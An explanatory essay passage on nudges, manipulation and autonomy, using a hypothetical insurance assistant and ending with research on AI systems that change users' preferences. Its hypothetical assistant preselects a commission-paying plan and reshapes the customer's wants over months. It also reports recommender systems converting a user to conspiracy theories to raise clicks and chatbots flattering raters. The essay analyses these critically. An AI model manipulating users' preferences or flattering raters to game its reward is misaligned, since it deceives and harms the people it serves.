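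Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of the bias. They estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. For nudges that provide information or offer help such as reminders, they found evidence that the average effect is zero. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, they estimated 0.12, but the evidence didn't settle whether there was any average effect. Results varied so much that some nudges might work well even if the average effect is close to zero, so the title doesn't mean that nudges never work.

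Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of unpublished studies by obtaining the complete records of two large "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies in the United States. The records covered 126 trials and 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive signs that the units had underreported results in which a nudge backfired, so even these records may slightly overstate how well nudges work.

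A later synthesis of research on nudges pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper on how people regulate their own behaviour, the synthesis found an average effect of 0.27. One method of correcting for bias left this almost unchanged, while another reduced it to about zero. The researchers behind the synthesis warn that such methods can overcorrect, and conclude that nudges have modest, uneven effects.

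The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that an average over such different interventions is meaningless anyway. A pension default and a rearranged salad bar have little in common. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) add in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that nobody can yet reliably predict when a nudge will work, fail or backfire. So we can't use these figures to predict how many buyers would keep the plan the assistant preselects. The figures also come largely from attempts to help people. The dark patterns Luguri and Strahilevitz tested, which copied companies' sales tactics, had much larger effects.

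In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Dung (2025) argues that it is mostly a mistake to regard weak nudges as harmless. If the objection to a government nudge is that citizens can't see it and so can't hold anyone to account for it, the objection is just as strong when the nudge barely works. But a weaker nudge has smaller benefits, so it can be harder to justify than a strong one.

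A small average effect doesn't show that the influence on each person was slight. If a default raises enrolment by 1.4 percentage points, it may have determined what one or two people in every hundred did, while the rest did what they would have done anyway.

### The argument that framing is unavoidable

Some defenders of nudges argue that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon has to describe the risk as a survival rate or a fatality rate, and if she gives both, she has to give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. These defenders conclude that because people will be influenced either way, choosing the influence deliberately can't be manipulative.

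The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. Jones isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, being unable to avoid all non-rational influence doesn't by itself make it acceptable to use such influence on purpose.

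The example defeats the argument as stated, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones meant to harm his rival, whereas a surgeon who mentions the survival rate may be trying to stop her patient from panicking. Jones could also have stood still and left the bumping to chance, but a surgeon who knows about framing effects has no comparable way to abstain. Whichever figure she gives first, she knows which way it is likely to push the patient. If she tosses a coin to decide, she is still choosing to let the result influence him.

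The surgeon can still counter the push by giving both figures and telling the patient that people often react to them differently. No presentation is neutral, so nobody can reasonably demand a neutral one, but that doesn't justify any particular presentation. She needs a further reason for her choice, and making things clearer to the patient is a much better reason than filling her operating list.

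The argument is an even weaker defense of the owner of Nadia's assistant. A list must have some order, but it needn't have a preselected plan. The assistant could wait for Nadia to choose, and it could list the cheapest plan first or ask her how to sort them.

### Why even good nudges upset autonomy

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch tries to explain why people feel uneasy even about nudges that are harmless, well meant and easy to avoid. He first separates two things we value in autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what happens in one's life, and non-alienation is living by one's deep commitments.

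A person can have the final say over a choice without staying true to his commitments, and vice versa. Suppose a man is deeply committed to a diet but gives in to a dessert. He has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son snatches the dessert away while he protests, he stays true to his commitments but loses the final say.

A good nudge seems to let a person keep the final say and act on his own commitments. In Enoch's main example, a man keeps kosher but sometimes weakens when he sees bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows this and always places the bacon away from eye level. The man can still take it at no extra cost, so he keeps the final say, and he does what he is committed to doing. Yet Enoch thinks the man's choice is less than fully autonomous.

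Enoch thinks the problem is that the nudge cuts the link between the two values. If the customer had seen the bacon and resisted it, he would have kept to his commitments because the decision was his and he decided well. Instead, he keeps to them largely because of where the owner put the bacon. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target because a lucky gust of wind carried her arrow there. She hasn't achieved what she would have achieved by hitting it through skill. Many philosophers think knowledge similarly requires someone to reach the truth through good thinking, not just to think well and happen to be right.

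The word "because" needs care, since every choice has countless causes. A colleague's kind word that morning might have helped the customer resist the bacon, and nobody would call him less autonomous for that. Enoch counts only the facts that belong in a good explanation of the choice. If someone asks why the customer skipped the bacon, an answer that leaves out the owner's plan is inadequate. If the owner had put the bacon in the same place for no reason, its position would usually not be worth mentioning.

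This gives Enoch a reply to the unavoidability argument. He agrees that bacon has no natural place, but a deliberate attempt to steer someone stands out among the causes of that person's choice, even if an accidental arrangement would have had the same effect.

Autonomy comes in degrees on this account, and the more of a choice a nudge explains, the more it reduces the chooser's autonomy. An employer who gives her staff good reasons to save, but in a deep voice because she has read that people trust deep voices, is partly persuading and partly nudging them. When almost nobody rejects a default, the saver's own decision explains little of the outcome. A sign saying "Welcome to the nudging cafeteria" makes the loss smaller, since customers then choose to go in knowing they will be nudged, but Enoch thinks it would still be somewhat better if they chose the salad for their own reasons. He therefore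 holds that every effective nudge reduces autonomy to some extent, with at most a few exceptions in unusual contexts.

Enoch denies that a cafeteria owner who cares about a customer's autonomy must put the bacon right in front of him so that the customer deserves all the credit for resisting it. Enoch argues that autonomy is often not something to aim at directly, and that other reasons can outweigh it. This is reasonable, because people choose to make things easier for themselves, for example by not buying chocolate, and few of them would want a friend to bring some over to test them.

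Information causes more trouble for Enoch's diagnosis. Suppose a waiter tells a customer that a dish contains bacon, and the customer orders something else. A good explanation of his choice would mention what the waiter told him, so the diagnosis appears to imply that the waiter reduced his autonomy, which is absurd. Enoch replies that the waiter gives the customer a fact to reason with and doesn't bypass his reasoning. He admits that this reply adds a condition to his diagnosis. The condition is important because many nudges work partly as information. If Nadia keeps the preselected plan because she takes it as advice, her reasoning isn't bypassed, and we need to ask whether the advice is honest.

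On Enoch's view, a nudge is pro tanto wrong only if the relationship between the people involved includes a duty not to undermine autonomy in that way and to that extent. He imagines someone who waits until after a good dinner to discuss holidays, knowing that his partner gives way more easily when she has eaten well. Partners owe each other more than this, though they needn't avoid smiling when they raise the subject. Enoch leaves open exactly what people in different relationships owe each other.

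### Whether Nadia could easily resist

In *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013), Yashar Saghai argues that an influence preserves a person's freedom of choice only if she can easily resist it. She must be able to notice that something is pushing her towards an option and stop herself from going along with it if she doesn't want to, and her circumstances must not make either difficult. A preselected plan might therefore preserve freedom of choice for a rested, unhurried customer but not for one filling in the form in an ambulance.

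Case B seems to pass. Nadia can see that a plan is already selected, and she can pick another with one click. There is also some evidence that people resist nudges when they know what they want. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a finding that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

But Saghai's test takes a person's wants as given. The test is whether Nadia could reject the plan if she didn't want it, and she came to the assistant because she didn't know which plan to want. She can notice the preselected plan without realising that it was preselected because of a commission. Easy resistibility gives little protection to people who are asking for advice, though it is a good safeguard for people who have already made up their minds.

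If the assistant presents itself as an adviser, the preselection implies that someone has compared the plans and thinks this one suits her, when no one has. The owner benefits from her trust without earning it, and she may not look at plans she would otherwise have compared. This is mild interference, and on Enoch's account it seems to wrong her, since people who offer advice owe their customers better than this. If the assistant is plainly one insurer's shop, the preselection is more like a display by the till, and she has little to complain about.

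A health ministry that preselects the same plan because its officials think it best for her may reduce her autonomy, in Enoch's sense, as much as the owner does. But in the ministry's case, she is right if she takes the preselection as a sign that somebody thinks the plan would suit her. Motive matters here because it affects whether her natural interpretation of the screen is true.

The owner could disclose the commission. This might not change many choices, because *Emotion Beyond Bias* also reports that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they know about it. But disclosure would give Nadia a reason to give the preselection less weight as advice. It would also resolve any complaint that she had been misled, though not an objection to the steering itself.

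### Choosing which truths to show

In case A, the assistant told Nadia one relevant fact and did nothing wrong. But suppose it only showed her true facts that favoured one insurer. She would find no errors if she checked them, yet she might end up with a badly distorted picture of the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a milder form of this worry about nutrition labels, which might lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste merely by giving them one kind of information.

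A listener who knows how a speaker selects facts can partly correct for it. If Nadia knew that the assistant always mentions good drug cover, she could infer that a plan's drug cover was poor when the assistant didn't mention it. But Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a speaker can still change what people do by selecting information, even if they know exactly how he selects it and reason perfectly from it.

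Their main example is a prosecutor who designs investigations to persuade a judge to convict, but the same arithmetic applies to an online shop. Suppose the shop sells a product that suits 30 out of every 100 users. The shop can tell from its data which users these are, but the users can't. They all know the 30% figure, and each will buy only if the chance that the product suits her is at least 50%, so with no further information nobody buys.

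If the shop tells every user the truth, the 30 suited users buy and the other 70 don't. The shop can do better with a "recommended" label. It shows the label to all 30 suited users and to 3/7 of the 70 unsuited users, chosen at random. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, the label appears to 60 users, and the product suits half of them. The shop announces this rule in advance and keeps to it. A user who sees the label can therefore work out that

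chance that the product suits her = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%.

This is just enough for her to buy. All 60 users who see the label buy the product, and the other 40 correctly conclude that it doesn't suit them.

The fraction 3/7 is the largest that works. If the shop shows the label to a fraction *q* of the unsuited users, the chance that the product suits someone who sees it is 30 / (30 + 70*q*). This is at least 50% only if 70*q* is at most 30, which means *q* is at most 3/7. If the shop showed the label to a larger fraction, the chance would drop below 50% and nobody would buy.

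To see how the users fare, suppose a buyer gains one point from a suitable purchase and loses one from an unsuitable one. With these preferences, her threshold for buying would be exactly 50%.

| What the shop does | Buyers per 100 users | Suited buyers | Unsuited buyers | Users' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives no information** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tells everyone the truth** | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
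| **Labels all suited users and 3/7 of the rest** | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Labels everyone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label doubles the shop's sales compared with full disclosure. The users as a group are no better off than if the shop had told them nothing, while full disclosure would have earned them 30 points. The shop has used information about them entirely for its own benefit, without lying to anyone.

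The result depends on the strong assumptions that users know the rule and that the shop cannot break it. A real shop would be tempted to show the label to more people than it had announced, and users who suspected this would ignore the label. Real users also seldom know how accurate a label is. Many would take "recommended" to mean that the product probably suits them, and they would be deceived in the ordinary sense.

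### Whether the label is manipulation

Most accounts of manipulation give no grounds for objecting to the label if its accuracy is public, because it isn't hidden, applies no pressure and leaves nobody with a false belief. Every buyer thinks the chance is 50%, which is correct given the evidence she has.

Moti Gorin's account looks more promising. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the person's rationality. Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it pushes someone towards an option when she has good reason to choose it and not when she lacks one. On this account, people who reason impeccably can still be manipulated, which must be possible for the label to apply.

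As with Renzo's account, the verdict depends on which reasons count. If the facts determine users' reasons, a user whom the product doesn't suit has no reason to buy it. The shop knows this and still shows the label to 3/7 of these users, so it deliberately fails to track their reasons and therefore manipulates them. If the users' own evidence determines their reasons, everyone who sees the label has just enough reason to buy, and everyone who doesn't see it has good reason not to. The label then tracks reasons perfectly, because the shop designed it to put each buyer exactly at her threshold for buying.

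Whether a person's evidence gives them a reason for their choice seems the wrong standard here, because the shop controls the evidence. A manipulator could meet that standard by supplying evidence that makes the choice he wants look reasonable. Iago, for example, could say that he gave Othello a reason to suspect his wife.

Reasons based on the facts aren't enough either. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result to 3/7 of healthy people. If 30% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. The test is as unreliable as the label, but a doctor who uses it because there is no better one doesn't manipulate her patients. She passes on the best information she has, whereas the shop had better information and deliberately made it worse.

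The definition therefore needs the word "deliberately". With it, Gorin's account implies, plausibly, that the shop manipulates the 30 unsuited buyers even though it deceives none of them. It is less clear whether the shop also wrongs them. Card players conceal what they know, and a seller doesn't usually have to tell customers everything she has worked out about them. Users who understand the rule can also treat the label as a gamble at fair odds and decline to take it. The complaint would be much stronger against an adviser. If Nadia's assistant knew which plan suited her but showed her a "recommended" label that was right only half the time, it would still owe her the advice she came for, even if it disclosed the label's accuracy.

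### Facebook's experiment on news feeds

In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread through the posts people read. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer of the negative ones. Each time a user loaded her feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each group had a control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts regardless of emotional content. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages. The researchers then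 counted emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, a drop of about 0.07 points, and more positive ones. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, roughly a twentieth of the uncorrected average for nudges. The researchers argued that on a network of Facebook's size, even an effect this small could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they measured only words, and a user who sees that her friends are gloomy might leave a joke out of her own post without feeling any worse.

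Facebook selected among real posts, as the assistant does when it shows Nadia only some of the facts. It invented no posts and removed none from the site. It had to select somehow, because most users' friends write more than anyone could read. The unavoidability argument therefore fits the experiment well. But the reply to that argument fits too, because Facebook didn't have to test whether selecting posts by their emotional content would change users' moods.

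Most public criticism was about consent. According to the published paper, users had given informed consent to the research by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account. Journalists then found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The study's journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, issued a statement of concern. It noted that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow federal rules on human research, but said its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

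Some bioethicists, including Michelle Meyer, defended the experiment. They pointed out that Facebook was always adjusting its feed for commercial reasons without asking users to consent to each adjustment. It would be odd if the company could do this freely as long as it never checked how the adjustments affected people. This is a good argument against singling it out, but it doesn't show that users had consented to the experiment. If accepting a general policy doesn't permit a company to alter someone's mood for science, it is hard to see why it would permit the company to do so for profit.

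The effect was tiny, but that doesn't answer the complaint either. Facebook ran the experiment to find out how large the effect would be, so it didn't know beforehand. It could have asked for volunteers, or told the participants afterwards what it had done, but it did neither.

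## When an influence changes what a person wants

Facebook altered its users' feeds for a week and barely changed what they wrote. In case G, by contrast, the assistant influences Nadia for months, until she sincerely wants full cover instead of a cheap plan. If it then sells her full cover, she gets what she wants and has nothing to complain about by her present standards. Anyone who objects to what the assistant did has to ask whether the new preference is really hers.

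An influence can't be wrongful just because it gives a person a new desire. Parents, teachers and friends shape most of what people want.

### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. The driver racing to the tobacco shop doesn't want her craving to move her, so she acts on a desire that isn't fully hers. A contented smoker with the same craving acts on her own desire, because she is happy to be moved by it. Gerald Dworkin also made autonomy depend on what a person endorses on reflection, and he denied that anyone could say in advance what an autonomous person would value. Philosophers call such views structural because, in their simplest form, the answer depends only on how a person's desires fit together.

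Endorsement is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "identifying" with a desire might just mean admitting that it is part of you, but then an addict can identify with her addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because a man may dislike his competitiveness even though it is plainly his and he is responsible for what it leads him to do.

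A more serious problem is that whoever implants a desire can also implant the person's endorsement of it. Suppose the assistant shows Nadia advertisements for full cover along with articles praising people who prepare for every risk. She comes to want full cover and to be proud of wanting it. We could ask whether she also endorses her pride, but the assistant may have produced that endorsement too, and the same is true at every higher level. Most defenders of the structural view respond by adding a condition about how the person came to reflect as she does, as Dworkin did in his later work. They must then say which histories are acceptable.

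### Knowing how a desire arose

John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how it arose. A woman might learn that her longing for a sports car began with advertisements she saw as a child. On Christman's test, the desire is hers only if she would still want the car, rather than lose interest out of embarrassment. The test does not require us to decide whether the advertisers did anything wrong.

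The test faces a problem when someone's upbringing has also shaped the standards by which she would judge that upbringing. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement and feels no inner conflict about it. If she learned how her society had taught her to want it, she might approve of that too. Christman would then have to call her autonomous, but Enoch thinks her wholehearted agreement shows how deep the oppression goes.

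Christman comes close to accepting this result. He seems partly motivated by the fear that if we call oppressed people non-autonomous, others will feel entitled to overrule them. Enoch shares this fear but thinks we should address it when deciding how to respond to oppressed people's preferences, not when deciding whether those preferences are their own.

Other philosophers argue that no autonomous person could want to starve herself for so little. Enoch also rejects this view, because a woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that didn't expect it of her, and her preference could then be her own. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference still wouldn't be fully that person's own.

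### Adapting to what is available

The hungry woman has what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a preference that a person forms because of which options are open to her. The standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Settling for second best is different from forming an adaptive preference. Enoch imagines a teenager who wants above all to compose great music but learns that she lacks the talent, so she studies philosophy, which she is good at. If she would still rather be a great composer, her preferences haven't changed. Her preference for philosophy is adaptive only if she comes to prefer it even to being a great composer. A fox who leaves the grapes because the climb is dangerous hasn't adapted in this sense, since he is only weighing the danger against the grapes.

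This distinction affects how we should treat people with few options. Suppose a woman's community lets her choose only between becoming a man's third wife and living alone in disgrace. She may sensibly choose the marriage while wishing she had other choices. Taking that option away would make her situation worse, but her choosing it doesn't justify limiting her to those two options.

Adapting is irrational in one way. The teenager has changed her mind because it hurts to want what she can't have, and she has learned nothing that makes philosophy more attractive or music less so. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered you money to believe it. But adapting may give her a happier life, and he doesn't think this kind of irrationality makes her preference any less her own.

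### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch thinks we have to judge the history of a preference morally to tell whether it is autonomous. On his account, a preference is not autonomous if an injustice to the person who holds it shaped it in an appropriate way. The hungry woman decides what she eats, so she has what he calls sovereignty. She also lives by her deep commitments, but she has them only because her society wronged her, so her choices lack the value of non-alienation. Enoch says she is more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her own life, even if she doesn't feel alienated.

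The phrase "in an appropriate way" excludes accidental connections. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room that happens to contain a piano, the man may grow to love playing it. The kidnapping is part of how he came to love it, but its injustice has nothing to do with why he enjoys it, so Enoch counts the preference as the man's own. Enoch admits he can't say precisely which connections are appropriate.

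Autonomy comes in degrees on this account. A preference is less autonomous the worse the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference. A person can also make a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how it arose and then endorsing it. False beliefs and inner conflict can also make a preference less autonomous.

To see what the criterion adds, suppose two teenagers both come to prefer philosophy to music. The first lacked the talent to compose. The second had it, but the music schools in her country refuse to admit girls. Neither believes anything false, and both are now glad to be philosophers. For Enoch, the first teenager's preference may be fully her own, but the second's is not, unless she has since made it her own. If each lets a friend take her musical instruments permanently, the first gives valid consent, but the second's consent may lack its full force, even if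 the friend had nothing to do with the schools.

This verdict is open to doubt. The second teenager has a complaint against the schools that the first lacks, but she could have this complaint even if her love of philosophy were entirely her own. Enoch relies here on the idea of authorship and concedes he has no deeper analysis of it. The idea is persuasive for the hungry woman, who still gives up food because of what her society taught her, but less so for someone who has discovered a subject she loves.

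Enoch thinks that when a person's preference is non-autonomous, one important reason for leaving her choices alone becomes weaker and may disappear, but that this gives no reason to interfere. Other reasons against interfering remain. Interventions often fail, outsiders seldom know enough about a person's history, and overruling her would still attack her sovereignty.

### Pettigrew's objections

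Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a violently homophobic society who values self-sufficiency and would like to overcome his oppression alone. He can't, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. He comes to love working with them, and would now choose to do so even if he could succeed by himself. Injustice towards him produced this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous.

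Enoch can't treat the activist like the kidnapped pianist, because the injustice is central to why the activist values fighting it alongside others. A better reply is that the activist has made the preference his own, since he endorses his new commitment knowing what his society did to him. But this reply brings Enoch close to Christman, because it defends the preference on the ground that the activist accepts it knowing how it arose. Enoch can still distinguish the activist from the hungry woman by requiring, as he suggests, that injustice did not also produce the endorsement.

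Pettigrew's other example is a society that scolds girls when they are cruel or selfish but never corrects boys, because it thinks men are naturally wise. The women grow up with better values than the men. Pettigrew is reluctant to say that these values are any less the women's own, although an unjust system produced them. Here the comparison with the pianist does help Enoch. Girls would have learned the same lessons from the same scolding if boys had been corrected too, so the unfairness doesn't explain why the women value kindness.

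Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's criterion may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Women come to be moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, so everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are truly people's own. But for Enoch, whether they are people's own depends on whether the society is oppressive.

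Enoch anticipated this circularity and says that the injustice that makes a preference non-autonomous can't be the attack on the person's autonomy itself. He therefore has to find something else unjust about Pettigrew's society, and he probably can. If it closes other roles to women because they are women, this is unjust on most theories of justice, whether or not any woman wanted those roles. If every role is open to everyone and nobody suffers for choosing an unusual one, it is harder to identify an injustice, but also harder to be confident that people's preferences aren't their own. Enoch's reply avoids circularity as long as we can identify injustice without first asking whose preferences are autonomous.

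### The parallel with moralised freedom

Enoch took his idea from Nozick, who used a moral baseline to identify threats. Enoch's account closely resembles the view that only wrongful interference makes a person unfree. Both require us to know what people are entitled to before we can classify what happened to them. The two teenagers can therefore have identical preferences but differ in autonomy, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about which teenager's preferences are her own.

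But Nozick and Bader define unfreedom by wrongful constraints alone, so bad luck can't make anyone unfree on their definitions. Enoch isn't offering a definition of autonomy, so he can say that a craving someone hates isn't fully hers even if it came from bad luck. He also allows that an injustice can make preferences less autonomous when other considerations outweigh it. If an emergency justified the government in violating someone's rights, her preferences might still be less autonomous as a result.

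The two accounts also differ in how easily they handle the prisoner. Suppose a justly convicted man grows so used to prison that he prefers it to life outside. No injustice shaped this preference, so on Enoch's account it may be his own. That is surprising, but much less so than the other account's implication that a man justly locked in a cell isn't unfree. Now suppose he is innocent and the state releases him. Nobody makes him unfree to leave any longer, but he may still want to stay, and that preference has the same unjust history. Although removing an obstacle can restore freedom at once, a person may need years to work out which of her wants to keep.

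Enoch avoids the circularity that Cohen found in Nozick because he doesn't infer an injustice from a lack of autonomy. But this also means he can't say that the assistant wrongs Nadia simply because it leaves her with preferences that aren't her own, since some other injustice has to come first.

### What Nadia came to want

On the structural view, Nadia's wish for full cover is her own if she endorses it, and in case G she probably does. Christman would ask whether she would reject the wish if she knew what the assistant had done. She might be furious with the owner and still think a sensible person buys full cover. But she would be judging with the outlook the assistant helped to give her, so we could learn little from her answer.

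Enoch would have us look at what the assistant did in the months in between. If it repeatedly used false notices, as in case E, it wronged her each time, and a preference that grew out of those wrongs is less than fully hers. If it only told her true and relevant things about what hospital treatment costs, she has learned something, and her underlying wish may not have changed. Perhaps she always wanted to be safe from ruin and now knows that the cheap plan wouldn't protect her.

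The case is harder to judge if everything Nadia saw was true and harmless by itself, but the assistant chose each item because it would make her want more insurance. To avoid circular reasoning, Enoch would need to find an injustice other than the effect on her autonomy. There is a plausible one if the assistant offered to help her get what she wanted, because an adviser who takes on a customer's aims and then quietly works to replace them breaks the commitment that made her trust him.

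Many recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products each user sees, come with no such promise. Nora Ammann proposes a test that doesn't depend on one. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, depending on how the change happens, not on whether the new values are better. She suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it.

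Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches the videos a recommender system shows him and ends up obsessed. Ammann finds the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate. The third case is in between, because the viewer didn't set out to change but was much freer to stop than the cult member.

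Nadia's case shows that being able to stop an influence isn't enough. She could have closed the assistant at any time, but she didn't know it was changing what she wanted, so she had no reason to. Ammann's test should therefore require that people can notice the change as well as stop it. Even then, the test would be hard to apply to the hungry woman, who may be actively trying to live up to what her society expects of her.

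In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes. An assistant would also fail Nadia if it held her to her first request after, say, she had a child and her priorities changed. Two economics papers reach similar conclusions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system acting for someone might pursue her stated goal while making her less able to revise it. It argues that, besides having their preferences satisfied, people should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, be able to revise their ends, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that autonomy can't be just one more thing people prefer, because it is also a condition under which they form their preferences. This seems right, because otherwise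 an assistant could solve the problem by making Nadia care less about her autonomy.

### AI systems that change the standard they are judged by

Engineers face a practical version of this problem. They often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to each thing the system does, so that it learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. They may intend this rule to represent what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method normally assumes the user's wants stay fixed. If the system can change those wants, it can change the standard by which its own actions are judged.

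They therefore include the user's changing state of mind, θ, in the model. θ covers her wants, beliefs and emotions, and the system's action at each step can affect both θ and the world. Each possible θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. To judge a whole series of actions, we have to choose which θ should score each one.

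Here is an example with two steps and invented numbers. In the first step, the assistant shows Nadia either a plain comparison of plans, a few hospital stories or a flood of them. In the second, it sells her the plan she has come to prefer. Let θ₀ be her state of mind at the start, θ₁ after the first step and θ₂ at the end, and let *R*(θ, step) be the score that she would give a step in state θ. We can then calculate the total in three ways:

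- by her starting wants: *R*(θ₀, step 1) + *R*(θ₀, step 2)
- by her wants at the time: *R*(θ₀, step 1) + *R*(θ₁, step 2)
- by her final wants: *R*(θ₂, step 1) + *R*(θ₂, step 2)

The purchase itself doesn't change what she wants, so θ₂ is the same as θ₁.

| What the assistant does | By her starting wants | By her wants at the time | By her final wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain comparison, then the cheap plan** | 2 + 3 = **5** | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
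| **A few stories, then full cover** | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 + 7 = **6** | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| **A flood of stories, then full cover** | −6 − 4 = −10 | −6 + 9 = 3 | 5 + 9 = **14** |

The highest total in each column is in bold. Every column is about the same woman, and the arithmetic in each is correct. Judged by her starting wants, the assistant should show her the plain comparison, because the stories are unpleasant and full cover is a waste of money. Judged by her wants at the time, a few stories are best, because she will be pleased enough with the plan to make up for the discomfort, but a flood would upset her too much. Judged by her final wants, the flood is best, because it leaves her delighted with the plan and grateful for the warnings.

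The middle column adds scores from two different states of mind, which assumes that the scores are on the same scale. It isn't obvious that a 9 Nadia gives when frightened should outweigh a −6 she gives when calm. Even if the scores were on a common scale, we would still need to know which state of mind to judge from.

### Which standard existing systems use

Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks roughly follow the middle column, according to Carroll and colleagues, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Such a system can raise its total score by changing what she wants, even if this lowers its score at first. In one of their examples, a man named Bob initially hates conspiracy theories. The first attempt to draw him into them scores −100, but each later attempt scores +100 because he has become a believer. If the system plans far enough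 ahead, it scores highest by converting him.

Chatbots trained on people's ratings come closer to the last column, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which gives the system an incentive to win them over by any means that works, including flattery. A system that learns once what someone wants and then pursues it indefinitely follows the first column. Carroll and colleagues worry that a therapy chatbot of this kind might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking because its user approved of them at the start. This standard also doesn't always prevent a system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant that went by his starting wants should turn him into a poet and keep him one.

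An obvious remedy is to stop systems from planning ahead, so that they can't aim for the later benefits of changing people. This removes the incentive to convert Bob, because his conversion only benefits the system after several steps. But a short-sighted system may show a user clickbait that she clicks on today and that makes her distrust the site tomorrow, whereas a system that planned further ahead would take that distrust into account.

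These are arguments about incentives, and there is less evidence about how much real systems change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study before the 2018 American elections in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. That suggests a platform can affect people's attitudes. But the participants lost the whole site, including their friends' posts, so the study can't show what the recommender system contributed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that the power of newer AI agents to reshape preferences is still poorly understood.

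### The search for a safe standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows a system to act only if the user, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. If the plain comparison counts as doing nothing, both sets of hospital stories fail this test, because Nadia's starting self rates them −5 and −10 and rates the plain comparison 5.

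This protects Nadia, but it would also rule out a lot of help. A chatbot that persuaded a committed conspiracy theorist to check his sources would fail the standard if his present self would have preferred to be left alone. Kanwal and Tran object that the standard would often recommend inaction, which Carroll and colleagues concede. They go too far, though, in suggesting that inaction always fully meets the standard. When some action is better than doing nothing from at least one point of view and no worse from any other, the standard requires the system to choose such an action.

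Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should limit how the systems do it. One proposed limit is that a person should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back from her final state of mind. Another is that the system shouldn't set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values. Case G could pass both tests, because after the flood of stories Nadia is glad of everything that happened, and her wants may not conflict at all. Protecting her would therefore depend on the other limits Kanwal and Tran want, which are to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded.

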